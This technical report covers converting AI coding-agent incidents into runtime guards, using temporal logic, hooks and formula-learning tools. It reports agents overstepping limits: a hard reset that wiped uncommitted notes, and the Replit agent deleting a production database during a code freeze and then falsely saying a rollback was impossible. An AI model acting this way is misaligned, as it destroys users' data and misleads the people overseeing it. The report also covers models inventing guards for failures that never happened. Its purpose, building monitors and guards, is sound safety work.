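# Turning observed AI agent incidents into enforceable runtime constraints

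## The problem, shown on one lost set of notes

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Software around the model carries out each call, returns the result and usually keeps a log. When an agent deletes the wrong files or places the same order twice, engineers can use that log to write a rule, and a program can check the rule before each later action. Software engineering has two similar, older techniques. Runtime verification checks a running program against a formal statement of what it may do, and specification mining infers such statements from recorded executions. Both are harder to apply to agents, because an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and a rule fitted to one bad run may never match another.

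*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a six-week study of one personal repository of notes and documents, describes a coding agent that found a stopped rebase, ran `git reset --hard` and wiped uncommitted notes. Git is a version-control program that stores snapshots of a folder, called commits. A rebase re-applies a series of commits on top of another one, and it can stop partway when two changes conflict. A hard reset returns the folder to a stored commit and, according to Git's manual, discards any later changes to tracked files, which are files Git already keeps versions of. Because the notes had not been committed, Git had no stored version to restore.

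Developers of coding agents know this hazard well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists the hard reset among the dangerous operations that a simple instruction such as "reset the branch" can involve. OpenAI also observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the run.

In this report, a trace is the ordered record of one agent run, including its tool calls, their arguments and their results. An incident is a run in which the agent's actions caused or nearly caused harm, or broke a rule it was required to follow. A constraint, or rule, is a condition on what an agent may do, precise enough for a program to check. A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether a constraint still holds. A guard is a monitor that runs before a tool call executes and can block or change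 the call. A false block occurs when a guard stops a legitimate action.

A full trace of such a run would also include file reads, status checks and the rebase itself. Three kinds of event are enough to describe the loss: *edit* (a file changes), *save* (a commit, or a stash, which sets unfinished changes aside in Git) and *reset* (a hard reset). In these terms, the incident is "edit, reset".

### Three candidate rules

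The most literal response would be to block the exact string `git reset --hard` in that one repository. That rule would miss the same command in other repositories and other spellings of it anywhere. It would also block the reset even when the agent had just committed everything. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's actual fix was a script, `guard.py`, that compares every shell command with a list of text patterns before the command runs. Its pattern required "reset" directly after "git", so it missed `git -C <path> reset --hard`, which names the folder first. The script also blocked a harmless documentation edit because the command quoted a forbidden one in a commit message or search string.

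A second candidate blocks a hard reset while unsaved edits exist. This rule comes closer to the reason for the loss, and it applies in any repository. But it would wrongly block a reset when a user asks the agent to throw away a failed experiment. It could also block a reset after the edits have been saved, depending on what counts as a save. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi later replayed the incident with a newer model, the agent copied the uncommitted changes into a patch file, a text file that lists the differences, and never tried a hard reset. If it had then reset, a guard that counts only commits and stashes as saves would have stopped it unnecessarily. The rule would also miss edits that a person or another program makes outside the agent's tools, because they leave no *edit* event in the trace. OpenAI found that these were the edits at risk.

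The broadest candidate constraint blocks every hard reset. This would prevent notes from being lost that way again, but it would also block ordinary work. The Git manual recommends the command for cleaning up after a merge that ended in conflicts, removing unwanted commits, and moving commits to a new branch. A ban on hard resets also leaves other ways of losing the notes. The `git-discard-local-changes` rule in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) extends to checkout, restore, clean and dropping a stash, all of which can destroy unsaved work. It exempts soft resets and creating a stash.

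A guard can also change a call, for example by replacing `git reset --hard` with `git reset --keep`, which aborts if a file that the reset would update has local changes. The substitution might not have helped the agent much in this incident, because `--keep` also aborts when there are unmerged files, and a conflict during a rebase leaves files unmerged.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

A list of forbidden commands cannot express the unsaved-edits rule, because the rule depends on what happened earlier. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for infinite traces, and Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi presented a version for finite traces, LTLf, in 2013. Agent runs end, so the finite version fits them better. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents at run time, also treats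 a run as a finite sequence of tool calls. Four operators are enough here.

| Operator | Read aloud | True at an event when |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds at this event and at every later one |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at this event or at some later one |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that |
| p S q | p since q | q held now or earlier, and p has held at every event after that |

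The first three operators look forward. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, gives a typical example, G(¬auth → ¬access), which means "always, if the agent is not authenticated, it does not access the data". Here ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". "Since" looks back and is the past analogue of "until" (*Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, 2025). A weaker backward operator, called "once" in the monitoring framework *Reelay* (2026), is true if something has held at least once up to now.

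With these the unsaved-edits rule becomes:

G(reset → ¬(¬save S edit))

The inner part, ¬save S edit, means "there has been an edit, and no save since". The whole formula means that this must be false whenever the agent resets, so the agent must never reset while an edit is unsaved.

We can check the rule by hand, one event at a time. In "edit, reset", the first event is not a reset, so the rule holds there. The second event is a reset, and it follows an edit with no save in between. The inner part is therefore true, its negation is false, and the rule fails at the second event. In "edit, save, reset", only the third event is a reset, and a save comes between the edit and the reset. The inner part is therefore false, and the rule holds.

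The formula doesn't track which file was saved. If the agent edits two files, commits only one and then resets, the trace is "edit, edit, save, reset". The rule holds, but the changes to the other file are lost. To prevent this, the rule has to cover each file separately: for every file f, no reset is allowed while an edit to f is unsaved. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes obligations of this kind as the typical form for agents. Its example is a rule that an irreversible action on any object requires prior approval for that same object.

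### Safety properties

The unsaved-edits rule is a safety property, a kind of property that guards are well suited to enforce. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can repair the violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies this definition, from Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, to agents that use tools. "Edit, reset" is a bad prefix of the unsaved-edits rule because a later commit does not undo the violation. The rule's form is enough to make it a safety property, since it applies "always" to a formula that refers only to the past. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli showed that every formula of this form specifies a safety property, and *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) extends the result to finite traces.

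By contrast, the demand that the agent eventually save every edit, G(edit → F save), can be judged only at the end of the run, since a missing save may still come. The two kinds of property are easy to confuse when writing a rule. For example, writing the unsaved-edits rule as G(edit → (¬reset U save)), "after every edit, no reset until a save", adds a requirement that the save eventually happen, because "until" includes it. An agent that edits a file and stops without saving or resetting would break this version even though it has destroyed nothing.

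Blocking can enforce a safety property, because the guard needs to look only at the trace so far and the proposed call. If the trace complies and the guard allows only calls that keep it compliant, it stays compliant to the end of the run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves a theorem of this form for its own enforcement algorithm, which emits a harmless error call if the model produces no compliant call within a fixed number of attempts. *What Can Be Enforced?* adds that blocking never itself creates a bad prefix. Blocking can't supply a missing save, however, because there is no call to block. All such guarantees apply to the formula, so they prevent the harm only to the extent that the formula matches the harm and the *edit*, *save* and *reset* events match what happened on disk.

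### One failure, many rules

A reasonable engineer might write any of several rules after seeing the log of this incident. The table below compares the unsaved-edits rule with three others.

| Trace | Unsaved work lost? | Never reset | No reset directly after an edit | No reset without some earlier save | No reset while an edit is unsaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit, reset (the incident) | yes | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
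| edit, save, reset | no | blocks | allows | allows | allows |
| edit, save, edit, reset | yes | blocks | blocks | allows | blocks |
| edit, read, reset | yes | blocks | allows | blocks | blocks |
| reset | no | blocks | allows | blocks | allows |

All four rules block the recorded failure, so the record gives no reason to prefer one. Adding a single harmless run, "edit, save, reset", eliminates only the ban on every reset. Separating the other three rules requires more labelled runs, and those runs may never have occurred. More traces would not entirely solve the problem, because a run in which the user wanted the edits gone has the same events as the incident. The two runs differ in what the user wanted, which the three events do not show.

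Describing the rule in English leaves a similar gap. Beno tested 22 decision models, which answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of text, as judges of synthetic tool calls. With one-sentence rules, a model named Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the labelled hazards and interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. Adding examples of what falls inside and outside each rule raised detection to 98.2% and cut interruptions to 4.8%. Part of that gain comes from the test's design, because the labels followed the fuller text. Beno grants that a miss under the short definition may reflect a narrower but defensible reading, which is evidence that a sentence can support several rules even when it seems clear to its writer.

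### Enforced rules and advice in the prompt

A simpler response to the lost notes would be to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. The system prompt in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), for example, tells the agent never to run destructive commands such as a hard reset outside a stated exception. But the model may not follow such an instruction. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the agent's instruction files in *How Claude remembers your project* as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for anything that must not happen. A hook is a script that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. In Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, the script receives the proposed call before execution. If the script exits with code 2, the call does not run, and the agent receives the reason so that it can try something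 else.

Measurements suggest that the distinction matters. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models from late 2025 followed the instructions around a coding task. The models passed about 80% to 86% of individual checks on average, but passed every check in only about 10% to 28% of tasks. In one case, the system prompt forbade `git reset --hard`, but agents ran it when the user asked for it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a system named ContextCov, in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

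Advice still has one advantage over a guard, because a model can take into account that the user asked to discard the edits. A guard on the unsaved-edits rule blocks that reset too, unless someone has written in an exception. A guard also checks only the actions it is attached to. Anthropic points out that a hook on the file-editing tools doesn't stop the agent from changing the same files through shell commands.

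Turning a log into a maintained rule therefore takes several stages. The first are to establish what went wrong and label the events, infer a candidate rule, and compile it into a guard. The next are replay, which runs the guard over stored traces, and live trials. These tests show what the guard blocks correctly, what it blocks by mistake, and whether it catches variants, which are new runs that fail for the same reason but with a different tool, argument, order or task. Once the guard is in use, someone has to revise the rule as tools and models change, and retire it when it does more harm than good.

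## From raw log to labelled events: establishing what went wrong

Writing a rule from an incident requires a log of what the agent was asked to do, what it did and what changed as a result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the information investigators need. Its framework follows accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes. For an agent, these causes can include how developers trained or configured it, conditions during the task (such as an ambiguous request or a malicious web page) and errors in the run itself (such as overlooking an input).

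### What a log has to hold

Six kinds of record from their list matter most for writing a rule. The instructions (the system prompt and the user's messages) show what the agent was allowed to do. The calls with their full arguments show what it tried, and the results show what information it had at each point. The state of the tool before, during and after a call shows whether anything was lost. In the Git incident, that would include the contents of the uncommitted files just before the reset. Permissions show how the agent got access, for example through the user's credentials or its own account. The exact versions of the model, the tools and the harness (the software that passes the model's calls to the tools) let an investigator rerun the incident.

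Ezell and colleagues also propose keeping the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a false assumption. They caution that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it is better used as a lead than as proof.

No single party holds all of this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that the company deploying an agent can log the agent's overall behaviour, while the provider of a tool has a better record of the tool's effects. The records also expire, so if a user notices missing files two months later, the trace may be gone. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offer some customers agreements to store nothing by default.

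### A public incident without a log

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live production database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. heise's news report *Artificial intelligence* quotes Lemkin's screenshots, in which the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission after seeing that the database "appeared empty". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). The Stack notes that Lemkin did not post the exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

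| Field | What the public accounts contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Eleven warnings in capitals, and a directive in the file `replit.md` to change nothing without permission | The exact prompts and their order |
| Calls and arguments | `npm run db:push`, as the agent reported it afterwards | The recorded calls, and the commands behind this script name |
| Results | The agent's statement that the database appeared empty | The query, its output and the output of the push |
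| Environment state | One database served preview, testing and production | The contents before and after each call |
| Permissions | The agent had direct access to production data | The credentials it used, and any confirmation step |
| Software versions | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | The versions of Replit's agent, its system prompt and the database tools |

These gaps affect which rule an engineer would write. The agent reported that the database appeared empty before the push, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it was. If it was empty, an earlier command had deleted the data, and a rule against the push would not have saved it. If the data was still there and the query had failed, the push is the call to block.

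The agent's explanation can't replace the log either. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent about the events, it claimed to have "panicked instead of thinking". It also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

Public incident databases do not fill the gaps. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* collects five press reports on the deletion and adds a machine-made classification, "Lack of capability or robustness", which is too vague for an engineer to derive a rule from. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which covers a later case, summarises the harm and names the model, but attributes the deletion only to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". In practice, only the companies and users who hold the logs can turn such incidents into rules.

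### Turning calls into propositions

Even a complete log must be labelled before a temporal-logic formula can describe it. Formulas are built from propositions, statements that are true or false at each event, such as "this call is a hard reset", so an engineer has to supply a labelling function L that takes an event and returns the set of propositions that are true there. A trace e₁, e₂, …, eₙ becomes the sequence L(e₁), L(e₂), …, L(eₙ), and the monitor evaluates the formula on that sequence alone.

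Every formula therefore gives the same verdict on two runs with the same labels, such as the run that lost the notes and one with a reset that the user wanted. Distinguishing them requires a new proposition.

Suppose the propositions for the Replit case were just *query* and *push*. The trace "query, push" would then describe both the incident and an ordinary database update. Adding *freeze* (the user declares a freeze) and *lift* (the user ends it) makes a useful rule possible:

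G(push → ¬(¬lift S freeze))

This has the same form as the unsaved-edits rule. It forbids a push whenever there has been a freeze and no lift since.

Detecting a *freeze* event is harder than writing the formula. When someone declares a freeze in ordinary language, a program has to recognise it before the monitor can use it, and every message the program misreads puts a wrong label into the trace. According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Masad announced a planning-only mode in response, and software can record a change of mode without interpreting anyone's words.

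At the time of the incident, Replit used one database for both development and production, so "this call touches production" would have been true of every database call. Another possible rule, forbidding changes to the production database during development, would therefore have stopped all database work. Replit's main fix was to give development and production separate databases, so the proposition is now true only of calls that touch the production database.

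A proposition can describe a command or its effect. Prisma, which makes database software, traces most data loss caused by agents to a handful of commands that alter a database's structure. One of them, `prisma migrate reset`, wipes the database, and another, `prisma db push`, changes it to match a description stored in the code. A proposition that matches only the exact text of the first command misses the second. The proposition "this call deletes stored data" can apply to both, but whether a push deletes anything depends on how the description differs from the existing tables. To label a push correctly, the program needs the state of the database as well as the command.

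Labels based on text patterns also go wrong when the same command can be written in several ways, as with `git -C <path> reset --hard` in the first incident. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on pairs of commands in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*. String comparison reported a change in 15 of 35 pairs that had the same effect. Comparison using the receiving program's own parser matched the human label on all 115 pairs in the sample.

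Adding propositions makes it harder to learn a formula from a few labelled traces. With k propositions, an event can carry any of 2ᵏ labels, so a single incident is compatible with many more formulas as k grows.

### Locating the step at fault

The next task is to decide which event the rule should target. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Language models are poor at finding this step with simple prompts. *DeFA* (2026) tested a baseline in which models judge a trace step by step, using Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures. Three models found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the traces and came within three steps in about 60%. *ReCast* (2026) ran the same kind of baseline on Who&When and a second benchmark, TraceElephant, where models including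 GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash were between 11% and 32% accurate across the two benchmarks.

One reason is that later steps inherit the original mistake and can look more faulty than it does, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls "downstream contamination". In the Replit case, the original mistake may have been an earlier query that returned nothing, even though the push looks like the obvious error.

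A guard has to block a tool call before the harm becomes irreversible. That call is often easier to identify than the exact mistake step, which isn't always needed to decide where the guard should act. The first error may be a wrong assumption in the model's text, and a guard can act only on tool calls. The mistake step matters more for the rule's condition. An engineer who doesn't know it might block every push when the real problem was pushing after a failed query.

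### When the logged call is not the call that ran

All of this assumes that the tool carried out the call recorded in the trace. Yang and colleagues found that this is often false on Windows. A shell command passes through up to five stages, or "hops", between the model and the program that executes it. A hop can cut off a long command or remove quotation marks, so that `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`.

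The main data are 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Of the calls sent through Claude Code's Bash tool that carried code, escape sequences or long text, 12.0% changed in transit. Many of these changes left no sign in the trace. Among calls whose backslashes changed, 80.7% ran the wrong action without any reported error.

To find such changes, the researchers sent each recorded call down the same path again, but replaced the program at the end with one that only reports what it received. They then used the receiver's own parser to check whether the action had changed and, if so, at which hop it first changed. On their benchmark, they replayed failed runs with only the responsible hops repaired. Of the 173 failures that involved a changed call, 137 then passed, compared with none of the 187 that did not involve one. This is good evidence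 that the repair acted on the cause.

Judges that read only the trace did not reliably identify failures caused by the execution path. Two people labelled a sample of failed shell calls from the working sessions and agreed on 102 of them. The execution path had caused 56 of these. A judge that read the whole trace at once attributed 97 of the 102 (95.1%) to the language model and none to the path. A judge that went step by step correctly attributed 29 of the 56 to the path, but also wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 to it, which is close to chance. The new method identified 54 of the 56, with one false positive.

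The 95.1% figure needs some caution because the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. The figure also does not estimate the share of all agent failures that the path causes, because the sample contains only calls that failed with an error and the researchers drew it separately from each category of their own method's verdicts. The problem also depends on the platform. On Linux, commands that the harness passed to the shell as a single argument arrived intact in all 161,214 calls from one outside group of Codex sessions.

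Still, an engineer who trusted the trace in these cases would have written the wrong rule. If a harness cuts off long commands, a rule against long commands would stop the errors, but it would also block them on every machine where they work. Likewise, a guard that checks a call before the harness changes it may approve one command while the computer runs another. The log therefore needs to record both the command the model wrote and the command the receiving program got.

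### Checking a diagnosis against many traces

A single trace also cannot show whether a suspected cause is common, or whether it appears just as often in successful runs. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a system of language-model agents designed to answer such questions. "Scout" agents read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses. Each "investigator" agent then tests one hypothesis against every trace and marks it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A confirmed finding comes with its frequency and a list of supporting traces, which an engineer can check.

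This can reveal failures that produce no error message. On one set of expert-level academic questions, the system traced 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python to code that ran normally but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

Manglik and colleagues tested whether reports from Insights Generator help people improve agents. They gave software engineers a report and 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The unmodified agent passed 27.0% of held-out tasks. Engineers with an Insights Generator report raised the average to 57.4%, compared with 43.2% for those with a report from a simpler system built on Claude Code. Each group had only six people, and everyone in a group used the same report. On longer professional tasks, the agent's score rose only from 19.4% to 20.5%.

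The engineers in this study were improving task performance rather than writing guards, so the result is only indirect evidence for rule-making. An analysis run cost about $44 on average on the two sets with shorter traces, and about $174 per round on the longer tasks without a budget cap. The method also needs many comparable traces. For a deletion that has happened once, it can show how often similar calls were harmless, but it reveals little about why this one caused harm.

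### Rules for failures that never happened

A language model that looks for failures in a log can report failures that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small board game where they could establish the truth exactly. A model read records of past games, in which every move was tagged as legal or illegal, and chose which guards to add.

One of the available guards blocked a "special-rule violation", which in the game's code meant illegal castling, a move borrowed from chess. The move generator could not produce castling because it wrote only ordinary moves on a four-by-four board. The researchers could insert an illegal castling move by hand, and a deterministic program, the oracle, checked the records for one. If the model added the guard when the oracle found no such move, the model had invented the failure.

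Five models each ran 12 times on three sets of games:

| Games shown to the model | Real violation? | Runs that added the castling guard |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal castling inserted by hand | yes | 60 of 60 |
| All moves legal, no notable pattern | no | 0 of 60 |
| All moves legal, with a square repeated in some games | no | 15 of 60 |

In the third set, models justified the guard by citing repeated moves that "likely violate a special-rule", although the game had no such rule and the records marked every move as legal. The cases were spread very unevenly across models, so the 25% average is a poor guide to what any particular model will do. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, in 12 runs. Qwen3.7-max accounted for three, DeepSeek-v4-pro for one, and the other two models for none.

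Wang and colleagues then varied the setup and found that, when the model made a single proposal, it invented failures only if three conditions held together. First, the pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. When the researchers planted repeated squares, which matter in many board games, the model invented failures in 13 of 60 runs, compared with none in 180 runs for three equally visible patterns with no such association. Second, the list of rules had to be open-ended. Adding a sentence stating that the rules were complete reduced the count from 15 to 0 of 60. Third, the instructions had to presuppose failures. When a neutral prompt replaced the original, which used the phrase "failing games", the count was also 0 of 60. With samples of 60, the true rate in the last two cases could still be as high as about 6%.

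Engineers who ask a model to prevent the next incident can easily create all three conditions. They tell it that something failed, they rarely have a complete list of possible failures, and the model's training data covers many kinds of software error.

A test that asks only whether failures stopped cannot reject the invented guard. Wang and colleagues scored a set of guards H on a collection of games D as follows:

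S(H, D) = (games with no failure after applying H) / (all games in D)

If every game is legal, S is 1 even without guards. Adding or removing the castling guard doesn't change S, so S is no help in deciding whether to keep it.

The researchers also let models propose guards over four rounds and kept each accepted guard in place. This time they gave neutral instructions and showed the perfect score in each prompt. When the test accepted any change that did not lower the score, the castling guard was present in 1 of 60 trials after the first round and in 11 of 60 after the fourth. Repetition and the task of adding guards were apparently enough to make models invent the guard again. A stricter test, which required the score to rise, still accepted the guard in 2 of 60 trials on games with real failures, because the model proposed it together with guards that were needed.

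The test that worked required the model to cite, for each guard, a game in which the oracle confirmed a failure that the guard would stop. The castling guard then passed in none of the 60 trials, and both useful guards passed in all of them.

The experiment used one simple game, and the invented guard was harmless there because it never blocked a legal move. An invented rule about real tool calls could easily block legitimate work. Real incidents also rarely come with an exact oracle, but some allow a close substitute. If the log kept the state of the files, an engineer can confirm that the notes were lost by finding the reset in the trace and comparing the files before and after it, without relying on a model's reading of the log.

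## Learning temporal-logic formulas from good and bad traces

Once an engineer has labelled the events and confirmed which runs did harm, a program can search for a rule that separates the harmful runs from the harmless ones. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the smallest LTLf formula that is true on every trace in a finite set P of positive traces and false on every trace in a finite set N of negative traces. Here, the positive traces are the harmless runs and the negative traces are the incidents. A formula's size is the number of operators and propositions it contains, so F save ("eventually save") has size 2 and edit U save has size 3.

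Without the word "smallest", the task would be trivial. Any two different traces differ somewhere, so for each good trace a and bad trace b there is a formula φ(a,b) that is true on a and false on b. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, point out that these pieces always combine into a separator:

OR over all a in P of ( AND over all b in N of φ(a,b) )

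Such a formula is little more than a copy of the recorded runs, and there is no reason to expect it to classify a new run correctly. The main argument for preferring a short formula is that it has less room to encode individual runs, but it may also be too short to express the condition that matters.

### The smallest separator of two runs

In the lost-notes example, P = {edit, save, reset} and N = {edit, reset}, with one trace in each set. No formula of size 1 separates them, because a lone proposition describes only the first event and both runs begin with an edit. Exactly two formulas of size 2 separate them, F save and X save. X ("next") refers to the next event, so X save requires the second event to be a save.

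Neither formula would work as a guard. F save is not a safety property, so a guard can't use it to decide when to block. X save would block the second call in any trace unless that call is a save, even if it is a harmless file read.

The formula ¬reset U save ("no reset until a save") has size 4 and looks much more like a rule. It stops the incident at the right call, but one early save satisfies it for the rest of the run, so it permits "save, edit, reset", which loses the edit. The since-rule from the first section, which has size 8, forbids that run.

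| Trace | Harmless? | F save | X save | ¬reset U save | since-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit, save, reset | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| edit, reset | no | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| save, edit, reset | no | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| edit, read, save, reset | yes | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |

A single extra trace, "save, edit, reset" labeled "bad", therefore distinguishes the until-rule from the since-rule. It also rules out F save. X save still fits until someone adds a harmless run with a read before the save. Even then, the since-rule is not the smallest formula that fits, because F X save ("a save happens at some point after the first event") has size 3 and fits all four traces. Ruling it out takes another bad run, "edit, save, edit, reset". A program that searches for the smallest formula will return a shorter formula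 instead of the since-rule as long as one fits the traces.

The same thing happens with real learning tools. Zhang and colleagues describe two processes that share a resource and must never use it at the same time. From a trace of correct behaviour, an existing learner may return a formula that means only "process 0 starts at its first instruction". More traces wouldn't help, because every run of that program starts there. They also describe a robot that must not get stuck in a dangerous region R. From one good run and one bad run, a learner may return a formula that requires the robot to start in region A and then stay in region B forever.

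### How the programs search

The oldest of the main approaches fills in templates. Bathie and colleagues credit Texada, a tool from 2015, as the first to support all LTLf formulas. The user supplies a formula with blanks, such as "no x until y", and the program tries every combination of events from the log and reports the versions that hold throughout. Two different events chosen from *edit*, *save* and *reset* can fill this template in six ways. Three of them hold on the good run: no reset until a save, no save until an edit, and no reset until an edit. The last two also hold on the incident, so only "no reset until a save" separates the runs. The method is quick when the template has few blanks, but it can only find rules that fit a template someone has already thought of.

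Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran removed the need for a template in 2018 by handing the search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a version for finite traces. It works in four steps:

1. Fix a size n and draw a formula as a tree of n numbered nodes. Yes-or-no variables record which symbol each node holds and which nodes are its children.
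2. For every node i, trace w and position k, add a variable z(i,w,k) that is true if the part of the formula below node i holds at position k of w. Conditions tie these variables to the symbols. If node i is F and its child is j, for example, z(i,w,k) must be true exactly when z(j,w,k) or z(i,w,k+1) is.
3. Require the top node to be true at the start of every trace in P and false at the start of every trace in N.
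4. Ask the solver for a solution. If there is none, no formula of size n separates the traces, so try n + 1.

The first solution found is a smallest separator, because the search has already excluded every smaller size.

*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) adapts this encoding to one family of formulas. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees". Each side can contain a condition on the first step, a condition on every step and conditions that must keep recurring. The paper's tool, GR1MINE, fixes this temporal frame in advance and uses the solver only to fill in the parts without temporal operators. It first allows one literal (a proposition or its negation) per part, then two, then three. At each level it tries frames with few parts before frames with many, and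 the solver reuses information from failed attempts. GR(1) suits controllers that run forever, but agent runs end. On a finite trace, "p keeps recurring" means only that p holds at the last event, so the first-step and every-step conditions are the most useful for a guard.

A third approach generates formulas directly, from small to large. Bathie and colleagues' tool, Bolt, starts with single propositions and builds each larger formula from smaller ones. It stores each formula as rows of bits, with one row per trace and one bit per event. A bit is 1 if the formula is true of the part of the trace that starts at that event. On "edit, save, reset", the row for save is 010, the row for F save is 110, and the row for X save is 100, which is the save row shifted one place to the left. On "edit, reset", all three have the row 00. A formula separates the traces if its first bit is 1 on every good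 trace and 0 on every bad one.

To save memory, Bolt keeps only one formula for each pattern of bits. This does no harm if any separator will do, but it matters to someone who wants a particular rule. The two runs have five events in total, so every formula, however long, produces one of at most 2⁵ = 32 patterns. "No reset until a save" has the same rows as "eventually save", 110 and 00, so the search would discard the first formula as a duplicate of the second.

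Bolt stops this enumeration at size 8 because the number of formulas grows so fast. After that it combines the stored formulas only with "and" and "or", a problem called Boolean set cover. Only the first bit for each trace matters at this stage, because "and" and "or" don't look ahead in time. If N also contained "save, edit, reset", the formula *edit* (the run begins with an edit) would exclude that trace, *F save* would exclude the original incident, and *edit ∧ F save* would exclude both. A working combination exists exactly when, for every pair of a good and a bad trace, some stored formula is true on the good one and false on the bad one. Bolt keeps the 100 most accurate combinations of each size and builds larger ones from them. If that fails, it splits the larger of the two sets of traces in half and solves each part separately. The resulting formula separates the traces, but it may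 not be the smallest one that does, and it can be a rule nobody would want, such as *edit ∧ F save*.

### What current tools can handle

Finding a smallest formula is NP-complete, even for restricted parts of LTLf, and so is Boolean set cover. A program can check a proposed answer to either problem quickly, but no known method finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the input. In Roy and Huang's measurements with three propositions, their program generated on average about 56,000 formulas for rules of size 5, 536,000 for size 6 and 3.9 million for size 7, so each extra symbol multiplied that number by seven to ten.

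In *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) avoid part of this growth by searching a smaller language. Their tool, Scarlet, builds formulas that list conditions in the order they must occur, then combines these formulas with "and" and "or". It reports the first separator it finds and keeps searching for smaller ones. Scarlet has no "until", so it cannot express the until-rule.

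| Test | Traces per task | Time limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raha and colleagues | 50 to 2,000, of length 8 to 15 | 900 s | Scarlet 243 of 256; Neider and Gavran's SAT-based tool 171 |
| Bathie and colleagues | mostly 5 to 100 of each kind, of length 16 to 64 | 60 s | Bolt 14,374 of 15,595; Scarlet 11,468 |
| Kouteili and colleagues, GR(1) systems | 20 of each kind, of length 6 | 180 s | GR1MINE 60 of 60 |
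| Kouteili and colleagues, other systems | 20 of each kind, of length 6 | 180 s | GR1MINE 38 of 60 |

Formula size is usually a tighter limit than the number of traces. According to Bathie and colleagues, Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas larger than 15 symbols. Scarlet learned "visit three places in any order" from as many as 50,000 traces, though it failed to learn "visit them in this order" when given 6,000 or more.

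In these tests, the researchers generated the traces from a known formula, so the labels were right and the language could express a correct rule. An engineer with one incident can't be sure of either. The closest match in Bathie and colleagues' collection is a family of 500 tasks, each with a single positive trace and many negative ones that differ from it in only a few bits. One incident among many similar harmless runs is the same problem with the labels swapped. Scarlet solved 3 of the 500 tasks and Bolt solved 304.

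The since-rule is close to the limit as well. These tools use forward-looking operators, so they would have to write it as something like G(edit → ¬(¬save U reset)), which means that after an edit, the run never reaches a reset without a save first. Roy and Huang's grammar allows "not" only in front of a proposition, and one way of writing the rule in it takes nine symbols by their count. A single search limited to nine symbols generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. That is manageable for one rule about three kinds of event, but a real log has many more kinds.

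### Constraining the answer

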